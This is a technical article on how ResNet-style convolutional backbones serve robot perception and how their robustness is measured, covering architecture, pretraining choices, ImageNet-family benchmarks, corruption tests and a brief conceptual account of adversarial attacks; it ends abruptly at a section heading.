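# Robustness of deep convolutional image backbones in robot perception

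## How robots use convolutional image backbones, and what robustness means

A backbone, also called an encoder, is the part of a vision network that turns an image into features, the numbers that later parts of the network use. In many robots the backbone is a convolutional network, often a residual network (ResNet). A head then turns the features into an output such as the name of an object, a box around a pedestrian or a movement of an arm. Robustness is the degree to which the output stays correct when camera images differ from the training images, whether because the light has changed, the lens is dirty or someone has deliberately altered the picture.

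People measure robustness in several ways, which can give conflicting results. A robot may finish its job even though its network misreads many images, or fail even though the network scores well on standard image tests.

### Convolution, stride and pooling

A colour image enters the network as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the number underneath and adds up the products. For example, a 3 by 3 kernel for a grey image might have −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. The products add up to 0 over a plain wall, and to 540 over an edge with brightness 20 on the left and 200 on the right. The sums form a feature map, which in this case shows where the image turns from dark to light. Training sets the weights, and a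 layer usually has dozens or hundreds of kernels, each producing its own map.

A convolutional layer applies the same weights across the whole image, so an object that moves produces much the same response in a different place. The layer also needs fewer weights, since a 5 by 5 kernel has 25, whereas a unit connected to every pixel of a 100 by 100 grey image has 10,000.

The stride is the number of pixels the kernel moves between positions. A stride of 2 roughly halves the width and height of the map. Padding adds a border, usually of zeros, so that the kernel can extend past the image's edge. For an input n pixels wide, a kernel of width k, padding p and stride s, the output width is (n + 2p − k)/s + 1, with the division rounded down. Pooling also shrinks a map, but without learned weights. Max pooling keeps the largest number in each small window, and average pooling keeps the mean. Each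 number in a deeper layer depends on a larger patch of the original image.

### One image on its way through a robot

ResNet-18 is the smallest of the ImageNet networks introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). It has 18 layers with weights, most of them in residual blocks, each of which adds its input to its output. The table traces two images through the network, one of 224 by 224 pixels, the standard size, and one of 84 by 84, which is common in robot-arm research. The sizes for the 84-pixel image follow from the formula above and the layer settings listed in *Convolutions and More as Einsum* (2023).

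| After | Feature maps | 224-pixel image | 84-pixel image |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution (7×7, stride 2) | 64 | 112×112 | 42×42 |
| Max pooling (3×3, stride 2) | 64 | 56×56 | 21×21 |
| First group of blocks | 64 | 56×56 | 21×21 |
| Second group | 128 | 28×28 | 11×11 |
| Third group | 256 | 14×14 | 6×6 |
| Fourth group | 512 | 7×7 | 3×3 |

The backbone converts the larger image from 150,528 numbers to 25,088, arranged in a grid of 49 cells with 512 features each. The next step depends on the head. For classification, He and colleagues average each feature over the 49 cells and compute 1,000 class scores from the resulting 512 numbers. A detection head keeps the grid and predicts, for places in the image, what object is there and where the edges of its box are.

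Averaging over the grid is a poor choice for controlling an arm because it discards most of the information about where things are. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) instead follow ResNet-18 with a spatial softmax, a layer that turns each feature map into image coordinates. Their policy (the learned function from observations to actions) combines the results from an external camera and a wrist camera with readings of the arm's own position. It outputs seven numbers 20 times a second: three for the hand's translation, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. A conventional controller converts these into joint torques at 500 Hz.

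An 84-pixel image leaves 9 cells, compared with 49 for the larger one. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026) uses two 84-pixel views, one from a third-person camera and one from the wrist, for tasks that include placing a square nut on a peg. A coarse grid leaves less room for detail, but it does not rule out precise movement, because a cell can encode where something lies within it. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026), a study of image classification, changes the first layers for its 32-pixel images because the standard ones would shrink the maps too early. It uses a 3 by 3 kernel with stride 1 and no max pooling. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) uses larger images of 480 by 640 pixels, which leave a finer grid of 15 by 20 cells per camera.

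### Frozen, fine-tuned or trained from scratch

A robot's designer can take a backbone already trained on a large image collection and use it as a frozen encoder, keeping its weights fixed while the policy trains. *RRL* (2021) did this with a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs, removing the last layer and passing the resulting 512 features to a policy for a simulated robot hand. In fine-tuning, the designer starts from pretrained weights but lets them change during policy training, usually slowly. Training from scratch starts from random weights, so the backbone learns only from the robot's own data.

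Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, compared the three on the simulated square-nut task, with 200 demonstrations by a skilled operator. Diffusion Policy, their method, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a sequence of actions remains, with the image features guiding each step. The success rates, the shares of trials in which the robot completed the task, were these:

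| Backbone and pretraining data | From scratch | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-21k | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet-21k | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Vision transformer, CLIP | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Each evaluation used 50 starting positions, so the difference between 0.94 and 0.92 is a single trial. The drop from 0.94 to 0.58 is 18 trials, which is hard to explain by chance. The vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and relates them by attention, performed poorly when trained from scratch. Chi and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of data.

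Some of the poor record of frozen encoders may come from how designers compress the features, so that record does not show that frozen encoders are unsuited to robots. *Patch Policy* (2026) froze a vision transformer and varied only what the policy received from it. In a simulated task with cubes, a diffusion policy placed an average of 0.21 objects at their goals when it received one summary vector per image, and 1.73 when it received the features of every patch. The source of the pretraining images is a separate choice. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) pretrained a ResNet-50 for picking up objects on 16.3 hours of the project's own recordings, from 289 environments.

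All these scores come from tests in conditions close to those in training. A backbone trained from scratch on 50 demonstrations may fit one workbench very well without having been trained on images of any other, so its success rate on that workbench doesn't show how well it would work elsewhere.

### Where convolutional backbones remain in use

Two families of arm policy, Diffusion Policy and ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), account for much of the current use. Zhao and colleagues trained ACT by behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning to copy recorded demonstrations. ACT runs a ResNet-18 on each of four camera images, passes the resulting 1,200 grid cells to a transformer, and predicts the joint positions of two arms for many steps ahead.

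ACT and Diffusion Policy were still in regular use in 2026, often as the small model in a comparison. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested an ACT policy of about 52 million parameters, with its ResNet-18 trained from scratch, and a convolutional Diffusion Policy. It compared these with two vision-language-action models, which are policies built on networks pretrained on images and text. One of them, π0, has about 3.5 billion parameters. The memory benchmark *RoboMME* (2026) also includes a Diffusion Policy with ResNet-18 as its lightweight reference. In *S2A2* (2026), which adds sound to vision, ResNet-18 processes both 84-pixel images and maps of where sounds come from. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) uses a different convolutional backbone, the compact EfficientNet-b0.

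Convolutional backbones remain in use partly because they need little computing power. *Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget* (2026) runs a quantized ACT, whose numbers are stored at lower precision, on an entry-level Jetson, a computer small enough to fit on a robot. Camera-based detectors for driving also commonly use a ResNet to process each camera's image before a head places boxes around vehicles and pedestrians.

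Vision transformers have mostly replaced convolutional backbones in larger policies. RT-1, an early language-conditioned robot policy, used an EfficientNet (*Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies*, 2026). Most vision-language-action models now inherit a vision transformer from the vision-language model they are built on. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, combines two, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Small policies are starting to use vision transformers too. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) uses the small version of DINOv2.

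On a real arm, *Patch Policy* found that a policy using a frozen DINOv2 had a large advantage in one task and almost none in another. Over 20 trials each, this policy fully inserted a power cable 70% of the time, compared with 35% for ACT with ResNet-18 and 30% for OpenVLA-OFT. It hung up a tool 90% of the time, compared with 85% for ACT, a difference of one trial. The policies also differ in pretraining and in everything after the backbone, so these results do not isolate the effect of convolution. ACT took 8.6 milliseconds per prediction on a data-centre processor, compared with 11.0 for a DINOv2 version of Patch Policy and 61.7 for OpenVLA-OFT.

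### Shift, corruption and attack

A distribution shift is any difference between the images a model was trained on and those it receives in use. Moving a robot arm to a white table causes a distribution shift if all its training demonstrations took place on a black one. A corruption is a narrower kind of shift, such as noise, blur or fog, that arises independently of the model. Fog in front of a car's camera lowers the contrast of the image regardless of which network processes it.

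An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input, computed to make that particular model err. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) had full access to the policies they attacked, and overlaid computed patches on the camera images of a small wheeled robot with a ResNet-18 backbone. Human operators could then steer the robot to targets they chose.

Corruption tests usually measure the average case. The tester applies many random changes and counts the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. Dividing this accuracy by clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images, gives relative robustness: a fall from 80% to 60% is a relative robustness of 0.75. Attack tests aim at the worst case. The tester fixes a perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), the largest change allowed to any pixel value, and counts an image as correct only if no change within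 the budget produces an error:

robust accuracy = share of images x for which f(x + δ) is correct for every δ with max|δ| ≤ ε

Here f is the model and δ is the change. The two measures can differ widely. Suppose the model still labels a stop sign correctly under 999 of 1,000 random noise patterns, and the one that changes the label is within the budget. That image scores 99.9% on average and 0 in the worst case. Testers cannot try every δ, so they run the strongest attack they have. The robust accuracy they report is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack may lower it.

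The attacker's access to the model also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate which pixel changes will raise its error. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights and must either send the model images and observe its outputs, or compute the attack on another model and hope that it transfers. A robot that uses a public backbone can fall between these cases, because anyone can download the weights of a standard frozen encoder, even if the head behind it is secret.

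### From a wrong output to a failed task

A network error is a wrong output for one image, such as a detector missing a pedestrian in a single frame. A system error is a wrong result from the perception system after it has combined frames and sensors. A tracker that has followed the pedestrian for two seconds can bridge one missed frame, and a laser scanner may detect the person independently. If the detector misses the pedestrian in every frame and the other sensors do not compensate, the network error becomes a system error. A task failure is a bad physical outcome, such as a car hitting someone or braking hard for no reason, or a robot arm dropping a part.

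Policies that map pixels directly to actions have no separate tracker, but some still combine information from several frames. ACT, for example, can predict a sequence of upcoming actions at every step and average its predictions for the same moment, which reduces the effect of one bad image.

Errors at one level also don't predict errors at the next very well. Mandlekar and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning trains a robot to match recorded actions, which is only a stand-in for success at the task, and that success can change sharply from one round of training to the next. They therefore ran 50 simulated trials at regular intervals during training. Tasks can also fail for reasons that have little to do with recognition. In *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch* (2026), a robot that used vision to choose among candidate movements could pick a plausible movement with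 a pipette and still spill the liquid.

A robot in a closed loop acts, takes a new image and acts again. Whether this repairs errors depends on what kind they are. Let e be the gripper's distance from its target in millimetres, b the error in the network's reading of that distance, and g the share of the reported distance that each movement removes:

e(next) = e − g(e + b)

If g is one half and the readings are accurate, an 8 mm error from a bump shrinks to 4 mm, then 2, then 1. The effect of a single misread frame fades in the same way, but if b is always 3 mm, the gripper settles 3 mm off target, however many images it takes. An attacker who controls b in every frame can choose where the gripper settles. b may also grow with e, because images taken away from the demonstrated paths are unlike those in training. Once b is larger than e, each correction goes the wrong way and the error compounds.

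Zhao and colleagues encountered both effects when they tried to have a robot thread a velcro cable tie through a 3 mm loop. The robot has to correct each grasp by sight, and an error of a few millimetres in the first grasp can grow to more than 10 mm by the insertion. ACT lifted the tie in 92% of trials, grasped its other end in 40% and completed the insertion in 20%. They attribute the failures partly to the difficulty of seeing a thin black tie against a dark background.

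How often the policy receives a new image also matters. In simulation, without averaging, ACT succeeded in 1% of trials when it predicted one action per image and in 44% when it predicted 100. Success dipped slightly at 200 or 400, when the robot had almost no camera feedback. Chi and colleagues found a similar trade-off, and 8 actions per prediction worked best for most of their tasks. Longer sequences give errors fewer chances to feed back into the next prediction, but they also make the robot carry out more movement based on a single image, which may be corrupted or attacked.

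## ResNet on ImageNet: how residual networks work and what their scores measure

### Why deeper networks got worse

By 2015 the leading image networks had 16 to 30 layers. Kaiming He and colleagues tested whether adding more would improve plain networks, in which each layer feeds only the next. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 10 classes, a 56-layer network made more errors than a 20-layer one on both new images and the training images. Overfitting, in which a network memorises its training images and then does badly on new ones, therefore could not explain the result. The same thing happened on ImageNet, where a plain 34-layer network had a validation error of 28.54%, against 27.94% for an 18-layer one, and a higher error on the training images throughout training.

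This is called the degradation problem, and it is odd because the deeper network can represent everything the shallower one can. If 20 of its layers were copied from the trained shallower network and the other 36 passed their input through unchanged, its training error would match the shallower network's. A solution at least that good therefore exists, but training did not find it, even with three times as many steps.

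Vanishing gradients had earlier been suspected of causing this training difficulty. The gradient determines how each weight changes during training, and it can shrink towards zero as it passes back through many layers. Kaiming He and colleagues thought this an unlikely cause because the gradients they measured in their plain networks had not vanished. They guessed that very deep plain networks learn exponentially slowly, and left the reason for later work.

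### The residual block

Their remedy was the residual block:

y = F(x) + x

Here x is the set of features entering the block, F(x) is what its two or three convolutional layers compute, and y is the block's output. A path called the shortcut carries x around the layers. If the ideal output is H(x), the layers only have to learn the difference H(x) − x. When a block should leave its input unchanged, training can push the layers' weights towards zero, which is easier than making several nonlinear layers reproduce their input.

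The shortcut has no weights, so a plain network and its residual version can have the same number of weights. Adding shortcuts reduced the 34-layer network's error on ImageNet from 28.54% to 25.03%. The 18-layer network's error hardly changed, going from 27.94% to 27.88%, though the network learned faster early on with shortcuts. On CIFAR-10, a residual network with 110 layers reached 6.43% test error. One with 1,202 layers also trained without difficulty but had a higher test error of 7.93%, which He and colleagues attributed to overfitting.

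Shortcuts reduce degradation but may not eliminate it. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) compared simplified networks after a fixed amount of training. Going from 32 to 44 layers made the training loss 3.54 times worse in the plain networks and 1.51 times worse in the residual ones.

### The direct path for the gradient

A year later, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, worked out what the addition does to the gradient. Number the blocks, and suppose that nothing happens to the features after each addition:

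x(l+1) = x(l) + F(x(l))

Substituting this formula into itself, block after block, gives the features at any deeper block L:

x(L) = x(l) + F(x(l)) + F(x(l+1)) + … + F(x(L−1))

Call the sum of all the F terms S. Training needs to know how the loss E, the measure of error, changes with x(l). By the chain rule,

∂E/∂x(l) = ∂E/∂x(L) × (1 + ∂S/∂x(l))

The 1 is the derivative of the standalone x(l) term in the sum. It passes the gradient at block L back to block l unchanged, and the gradient through the layers is added to it. The two parts would cancel only if the derivative through the layers were −1, which is unlikely to hold for every image in a batch.

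In a plain network, the gradient is a product with one factor per layer. If each factor were 0.1, ten layers would shrink the gradient to one ten-billionth of its size. A shortcut around each layer adds 1 to its factor, so each factor would become 1.1 and the product would be about 2.6.

The derivation is only approximate for the 2015 design, because a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, follows each addition, and a few blocks also change the size of the features on the shortcut. The 2016 experiments suggest that leaving the shortcut unmodified still matters. In a 110-layer network with 54 blocks, halving the signal on every shortcut raised the error on CIFAR-10 from 6.61% to more than 20%. Putting a 1 by 1 convolution on each shortcut raised it to 12.22%, even though such a convolution could in principle learn to copy its input. Moving the ReLU and the normalisation ahead of the convolutions,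 so that nothing followed the addition, lowered the original network's error slightly, to 6.37%.

These results show that blocking the shortcut makes training harder. They don't establish why plain networks degrade, because the plain networks of 2015 trained badly even though their gradients were a normal size.

### From ResNet-18 to ResNet-152

ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 use the basic block, which has two 3 by 3 convolutions, each followed by batch normalisation. During training, batch normalisation subtracts a feature map's mean over the current batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. After training, the network normally uses stored averages instead of batch statistics. These averages come from the training images, so they may suit a robot's camera poorly if its images look very different.

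The deeper networks use a bottleneck block with three convolutions. In the first group of blocks, a 1 by 1 convolution reduces 256 feature maps to 64, a 3 by 3 convolution processes those 64, and another 1 by 1 convolution restores the 256. The bottleneck block has 69,632 weights and a basic block on 64 maps has 73,728, so the bottleneck handles four times as many maps with about as many weights. Two 3 by 3 convolutions on all 256 maps would need almost 1.2 million weights.

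| Network | Block | Blocks in the four groups | Multiply-adds per image | Top-1 error, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Basic | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.8 billion | 27.88% |
| ResNet-34 | Basic | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 3.6 billion | 25.03% |
| ResNet-50 | Bottleneck | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 3.8 billion | 22.85% |
| ResNet-101 | Bottleneck | 3, 4, 23, 3 | 7.6 billion | 21.75% |
| ResNet-152 | Bottleneck | 3, 8, 36, 3 | 11.3 billion | 21.43% |

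Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's first choice among the 1,000 classes does not match the label. Top-5 error is the share for which the label is not among the network's first five choices. The errors in the table are based on predictions averaged over ten crops of each validation image, so they are a little lower than single-crop errors.

Kaiming He and colleagues won the 2015 ImageNet challenge with a combination of six residual networks, which had a top-5 error of 3.57% on the 100,000 test images. A single ResNet-152 had a top-5 error of 4.49% on the validation images. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error had been 28.2% in 2010 and 16.4% in 2012, and a trained human has an error of about 5% on the same task. By 2017 the winning error had fallen to 2.25%, and the organisers retired the classification contest.

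The better features also improved results on other tasks. On COCO, a standard object detection test, replacing the older VGG-16 backbone with ResNet-101 in the same detector raised average precision from 21.2% to 27.2%.

### Better recipes and newer families

Much of the later progress on ImageNet came from changes to training alone. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) trained an unmodified ResNet-50 with a new recipe. They report 80.4% top-1 accuracy, compared with 75.3% for the original recipe at the same image size. The new recipe uses 600 passes through the data instead of 90, a different optimiser, and stronger augmentation (random changes to the training images). Some of these changes blend two photographs or paste part of one into another, and the network must then identify both objects. The full recipe took 110 hours on four graphics processors, and a 15-hour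 version reached 78.1%.

Wightman and colleagues also repeated one training recipe with 100 different random seeds. The accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, so a lead of 0.1 or 0.2 points between two backbones may be due to chance.

EfficientNet, which Google researchers introduced in 2019, enlarges a network's depth, width and image size together by a fixed rule. ConvNeXt, introduced in 2022, updates the ResNet with choices common in vision transformers, such as larger kernels and a different normalisation, but remains fully convolutional. *MAPS* (2026), a study that probes vision models with rendered 3D scenes, lists the accuracy of standard downloadable weights for these families. The table also includes the retrained ResNet-50.

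| Network | Parameters | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 69.76% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 76.13% |
| ResNet-50, retrained by Wightman and colleagues | 25.6 million | 80.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 77.37% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 million | 77.69% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 28.6 million | 82.52% |
| ConvNeXt-Small | 50.2 million | 83.61% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 88.6 million | 84.06% |

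ConvNeXt-Tiny scores 6.4 points higher on ImageNet than the standard ResNet-50, a network of nearly the same size, but only 2.1 points higher than the retrained ResNet-50. Perhaps two thirds of the newer design's apparent advantage therefore comes from training, although the two training recipes differ and this split is rough.

In 2025 Meta's DINOv3 project produced ConvNeXt backbones by distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce the features of a large one. The teacher was a vision transformer with 7 billion parameters that had learned from about 1.7 billion images without labels. The students have 29 to 198 million parameters, according to *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026). *DINOv3* (2025) reports that, on ImageNet photographs at 256 pixels, the students scored slightly lower than ConvNeXts trained with labels. They scored much higher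 on ObjectNet, a harder test described below, and on artistic renditions of the ImageNet classes, so ranking these backbones by ImageNet score alone would put the less robust ones first.

CoCa, a Google model from May 2022 with 2.1 billion parameters, was still in first place in May 2026 with 91.0%, according to CodeSOTA's unofficial leaderboard, *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026). OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet* also ranks it first. The best purely convolutional network in CodeSOTA's *ImageNet-1K* is ConvNeXt V2-Huge, with 650 million parameters and 88.9%. At this level, there is little improvement left to measure. Roughly a fifth of ImageNet's images show more than one kind of object but have a single label, so a model can lose points for correctly naming an object other than the labelled one.

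### ImageNetV2: the same test, collected again

Researchers had tuned their networks against the same 50,000 validation images for years, which raised the suspicion that the scores had become specific to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by collecting a new test set with the original method. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, and paid online workers to pick out the pictures that showed each class. They then chose ten pictures per class so that the selection frequencies, meaning the share of workers who picked each picture, matched those of the original set.

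Every model did worse, most of them by 11 to 14 points. ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% to 67.0%, a relative robustness of 0.86, and the much older AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%, or 0.78. The order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line described the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The slope of 1.11 means that the latest models gained slightly more on the new images than on the old ones. They would have gained less if years of tuning had fitted them to the old images. Two years later, Wightman and colleagues measured 68.7% for their retrained ResNet-50, close to the 69.0% that the formula predicts. Their five-point improvement evidently carried over to the new images, but it did not make the model more robust than the formula predicts.

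The remaining explanation is the choice of images. Recht and colleagues built two further test sets from the same pool of candidates. Average accuracy was 3.2 points below the original on a set of pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 2.1 points above it on a set of the most often selected pictures in each class. Across all the sets, accuracy varied by 14 points even though the labels were correct.

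Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching step. Only about ten workers had judged each picture, so the selection frequencies were noisy, and some ambiguous Flickr pictures scored high by chance and entered the new set as matches for clearer ImageNet ones. With 40 fresh judgements per picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new. After the team corrected for this, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Some of the remainder may arise because the two sets have different shares of pictures with several objects, a possibility that Anzaku et al. (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, draw from earlier work.

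I think this reflects better on the benchmark than on the networks. The old scores were mostly sound, but they depend heavily on how clear the images are, and a robot can't choose which images it gets.

### ObjectNet: odd poses and places

Web photographs usually show a chair upright, from the front and in a room, but a robot may find one lying on its side in a corridor. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* to test image classifiers without these regularities. Paid workers photographed objects in their own homes, following randomly chosen instructions for how to turn the object, where to put it and where to hold the camera. The dataset has 50,000 images of 313 classes, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. It has no training set, and its licence forbids tuning a model on the images.

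On the shared classes, networks from AlexNet to the best of 2018, including ResNet-152, scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. The objects were mostly centred and in full view, so hidden or cut-off objects do not explain much of the drop.

Clutter explains part of the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, drew boxes around the objects in the 18,574 images of the shared classes and gave six networks only the contents of the boxes. Their accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than on the whole images, and for bananas it rose from 27% to 70%. However, Borji's whole-image scores were lower than the original ones, and compared with the original scores the gain was only 10 to 15 points. Even on generous assumptions, accuracy remained at least 15 points below that on ImageNet. Borji also found some wrong labels and some objects that people can barely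 recognise. A robot system that locates an object before classifying it benefits from the crop, but a policy that takes in the entire camera image does not.

Two other tests each isolate one cause of error. *Objaverse* (2022) rendered 3D objects from 12 random angles against a plain background. A ResNet-50 named the object correctly in 21.4% of the images, but for 43.9% of the objects it was right from at least one angle. Twelve attempts would raise the second figure somewhat even if angle did not matter, so the gap overstates the effect of angle. In *Are we done with object recognition?* (2017), an operator moved objects back and forth in front of the iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. Networks trained on ImageNet failed mostly when the object was far away and therefore small in the image, as is common when a robot approaches something it has to pick up.

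Very large models have closed much of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on other test sets. *DINOv3* lists a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, trained on billions of labelled images, at 89.5% on ImageNet, 83.2% on ImageNetV2 and 74.3% on ObjectNet. Few robots could run a backbone of that size on their own hardware.

### Accuracy on the line

The straight-line pattern in the ImageNetV2 results is common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers, on pairs of familiar and shifted test sets. Models that did better on the familiar set usually did better on the shifted one, by a predictable amount. For 219 models on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. Changing the network's size, the length of training or the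 amount of training data moved a model along the line but rarely off it.

The fit is best after a probit transformation, which converts each accuracy into the corresponding point on a bell curve. Recht and colleagues had already offered a simple model of why this might be. Give each network a skill s, and let the difficulty of the images in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the chance of a correct answer depends on skill minus difficulty, then

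accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. Undo Φ, and accuracy on any test set is a straight-line function of skill, so accuracies on two test sets are straight-line functions of each other. Suppose the new images are harder by a fixed 0.33 on the probit scale. A network with 76% on the old test then drops to about 65%, and one with 90% drops to about 83%. The better network loses less without having any special robustness.

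In one task close to robotics, Miller and colleagues had networks estimate the pose of household objects from the YCB set, which robot-grasping laboratories use widely. They tested the networks on ordinary renderings and then on renderings with altered lighting and textures. Across 39 models, a line relating performance on the two kinds of renderings accounted for 97.5% of the variation.

The line predicts which of two backbones will do better after a shift, and it can be steep or low, so a high score on the old test is no guarantee of an acceptable one on the new. It also fails in several known cases:

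- **Tissue slides from a new hospital.** Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on a new one.
- **Plain random noise.** On CIFAR-10 images with added fog the line accounted for 99% of the variation, but with independent noise on each pixel only 44%. Noise with the same statistical pattern as the images brought it back to 93%.
- **Pretraining on other images.** For wildlife cameras in new locations, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch. For satellite images they stayed on the same one. Miller and colleagues suspect that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with a new camera position on the ground and are of little use from overhead.
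- **Attacks.** Two models with equal clean accuracy can differ widely in robust accuracy, depending on how they were trained.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the relation can even reverse. When the training data has both wrong labels and many features irrelevant to the task, the models that are most accurate on familiar test data can be the least accurate after a shift. If a robot laboratory records all its demonstrations on one bench and labels them in a hurry, the data might well meet both conditions, though none of these studies tested that.

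ImageNet accuracy is also a limited measure of whether a network can detect that an image is unlike anything it has learned. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 models on this task. Detection improved with ImageNet accuracy up to about 76%, the level of a standard ResNet-50, then declined very slightly. A backbone that scores above that level therefore offers no advantage in detecting unfamiliar objects to a robot that should stop in front of them.

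## ResNet-50 on blurred, noisy and texture-swapped images

ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet test networks on new photographs. A robot's image of a familiar object can also be degraded because the camera shakes, ices over or works in poor light. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, measured the effect of such damage by corrupting ImageNet's validation images in fixed ways. Their test set, ImageNet-C, has 15 types of corruption in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Many imitate real camera problems, such as Gaussian noise in low light, motion blur when the camera moves quickly, and frost when ice crystals form on the lens. Each type has five severities, so each photograph has 75 corrupted versions. The benchmark's rules discourage training on these corruptions, but researchers can tune a method before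 the test on four extra types, such as spatter on the lens.

### The mean corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Let E(s, c) be the network's error rate at severity s of corruption c, and A(s, c) AlexNet's. The corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)]

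and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, in percent. Suppose a network misclassifies 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% of images at the five severities of fog. These add up to 250. AlexNet's average error in fog is 81.9%, so its five errors add up to 409.5, and the network's corruption error for fog is 250/409.5, or 61%.

ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of clean images and has an mCE of 76.7. The second number is a comparison with AlexNet and not an error rate. Multiplying each corruption error by AlexNet's average error gives ResNet-50's own error, to within about a point:

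| Corruption | AlexNet's error | ResNet-50's corruption error | ResNet-50's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 83 | 77% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 82.6% | 89 | 74% |
| Shot noise | 89.4% | 82 | 73% |
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80 | 71% |
| Snow | 86.7% | 78 | 68% |
| Zoom blur | 79.8% | 80 | 64% |
| Frost | 82.7% | 75 | 62% |
| Defocus blur | 82.0% | 75 | 62% |
| Motion blur | 78.6% | 78 | 61% |
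| Contrast | 85.3% | 71 | 61% |
| Pixelation | 71.8% | 77 | 55% |
| Elastic distortion | 64.6% | 85 | 55% |
| Fog | 81.9% | 66 | 54% |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 77 | 47% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57 | 32% |

ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of clean images correctly, but on average only about 39% of corrupted ones. Noise and frosted-glass blur reduce its accuracy most, while changes in brightness have little effect. Elastic distortion has the second-highest corruption error, but only because that score is relative to AlexNet's error, which is fairly low for this distortion.

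The average weights all 15 corruptions equally, though no real camera encounters them equally often, and benchmarks for driving cameras use their own mix. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different versions of the ImageNet-C procedure, so small differences between papers' results may mean little.

### When absolute and relative scores disagree

Suppose network A correctly classifies 80% of clean images and 48% of corrupted ones, while network B correctly classifies 60% and 45%. B has the higher relative robustness, at 0.75 (45/60) compared with 0.60 (48/80) for A, but a robot is better off with A because A is more accurate on the same corrupted images. Relative robustness is useful for judging how far a clean test score overstates the accuracy the robot will get in bad conditions.

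Relative robustness has more than one definition. Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each network's clean error from its error on corrupted images, then divide by the same difference for AlexNet, so their relative mCE compares percentage points lost. ResNet-50 scores 105.0 against AlexNet's 100, and they conclude that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two. But AlexNet had fewer points to lose. Relative robustness can also be defined as accuracy on corrupted images divided by clean accuracy. AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% to about 21%, a ratio of 0.37, while ResNet-50's ratio is 0.51, which makes ResNet-50 clearly more robust by this definition.

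Choosing a backbone by clean accuracy can also mean choosing the less robust one. DenseNet-121, which feeds each layer the outputs of many earlier ones, has a clean error of 25.6%, higher than ResNet-50's, but a lower mCE (73.4). ResNeXt-50, a ResNet that splits its convolutions into parallel groups, is only one point better than ResNet-50 on clean images and has an mCE of 68.2.

### Texture or shape

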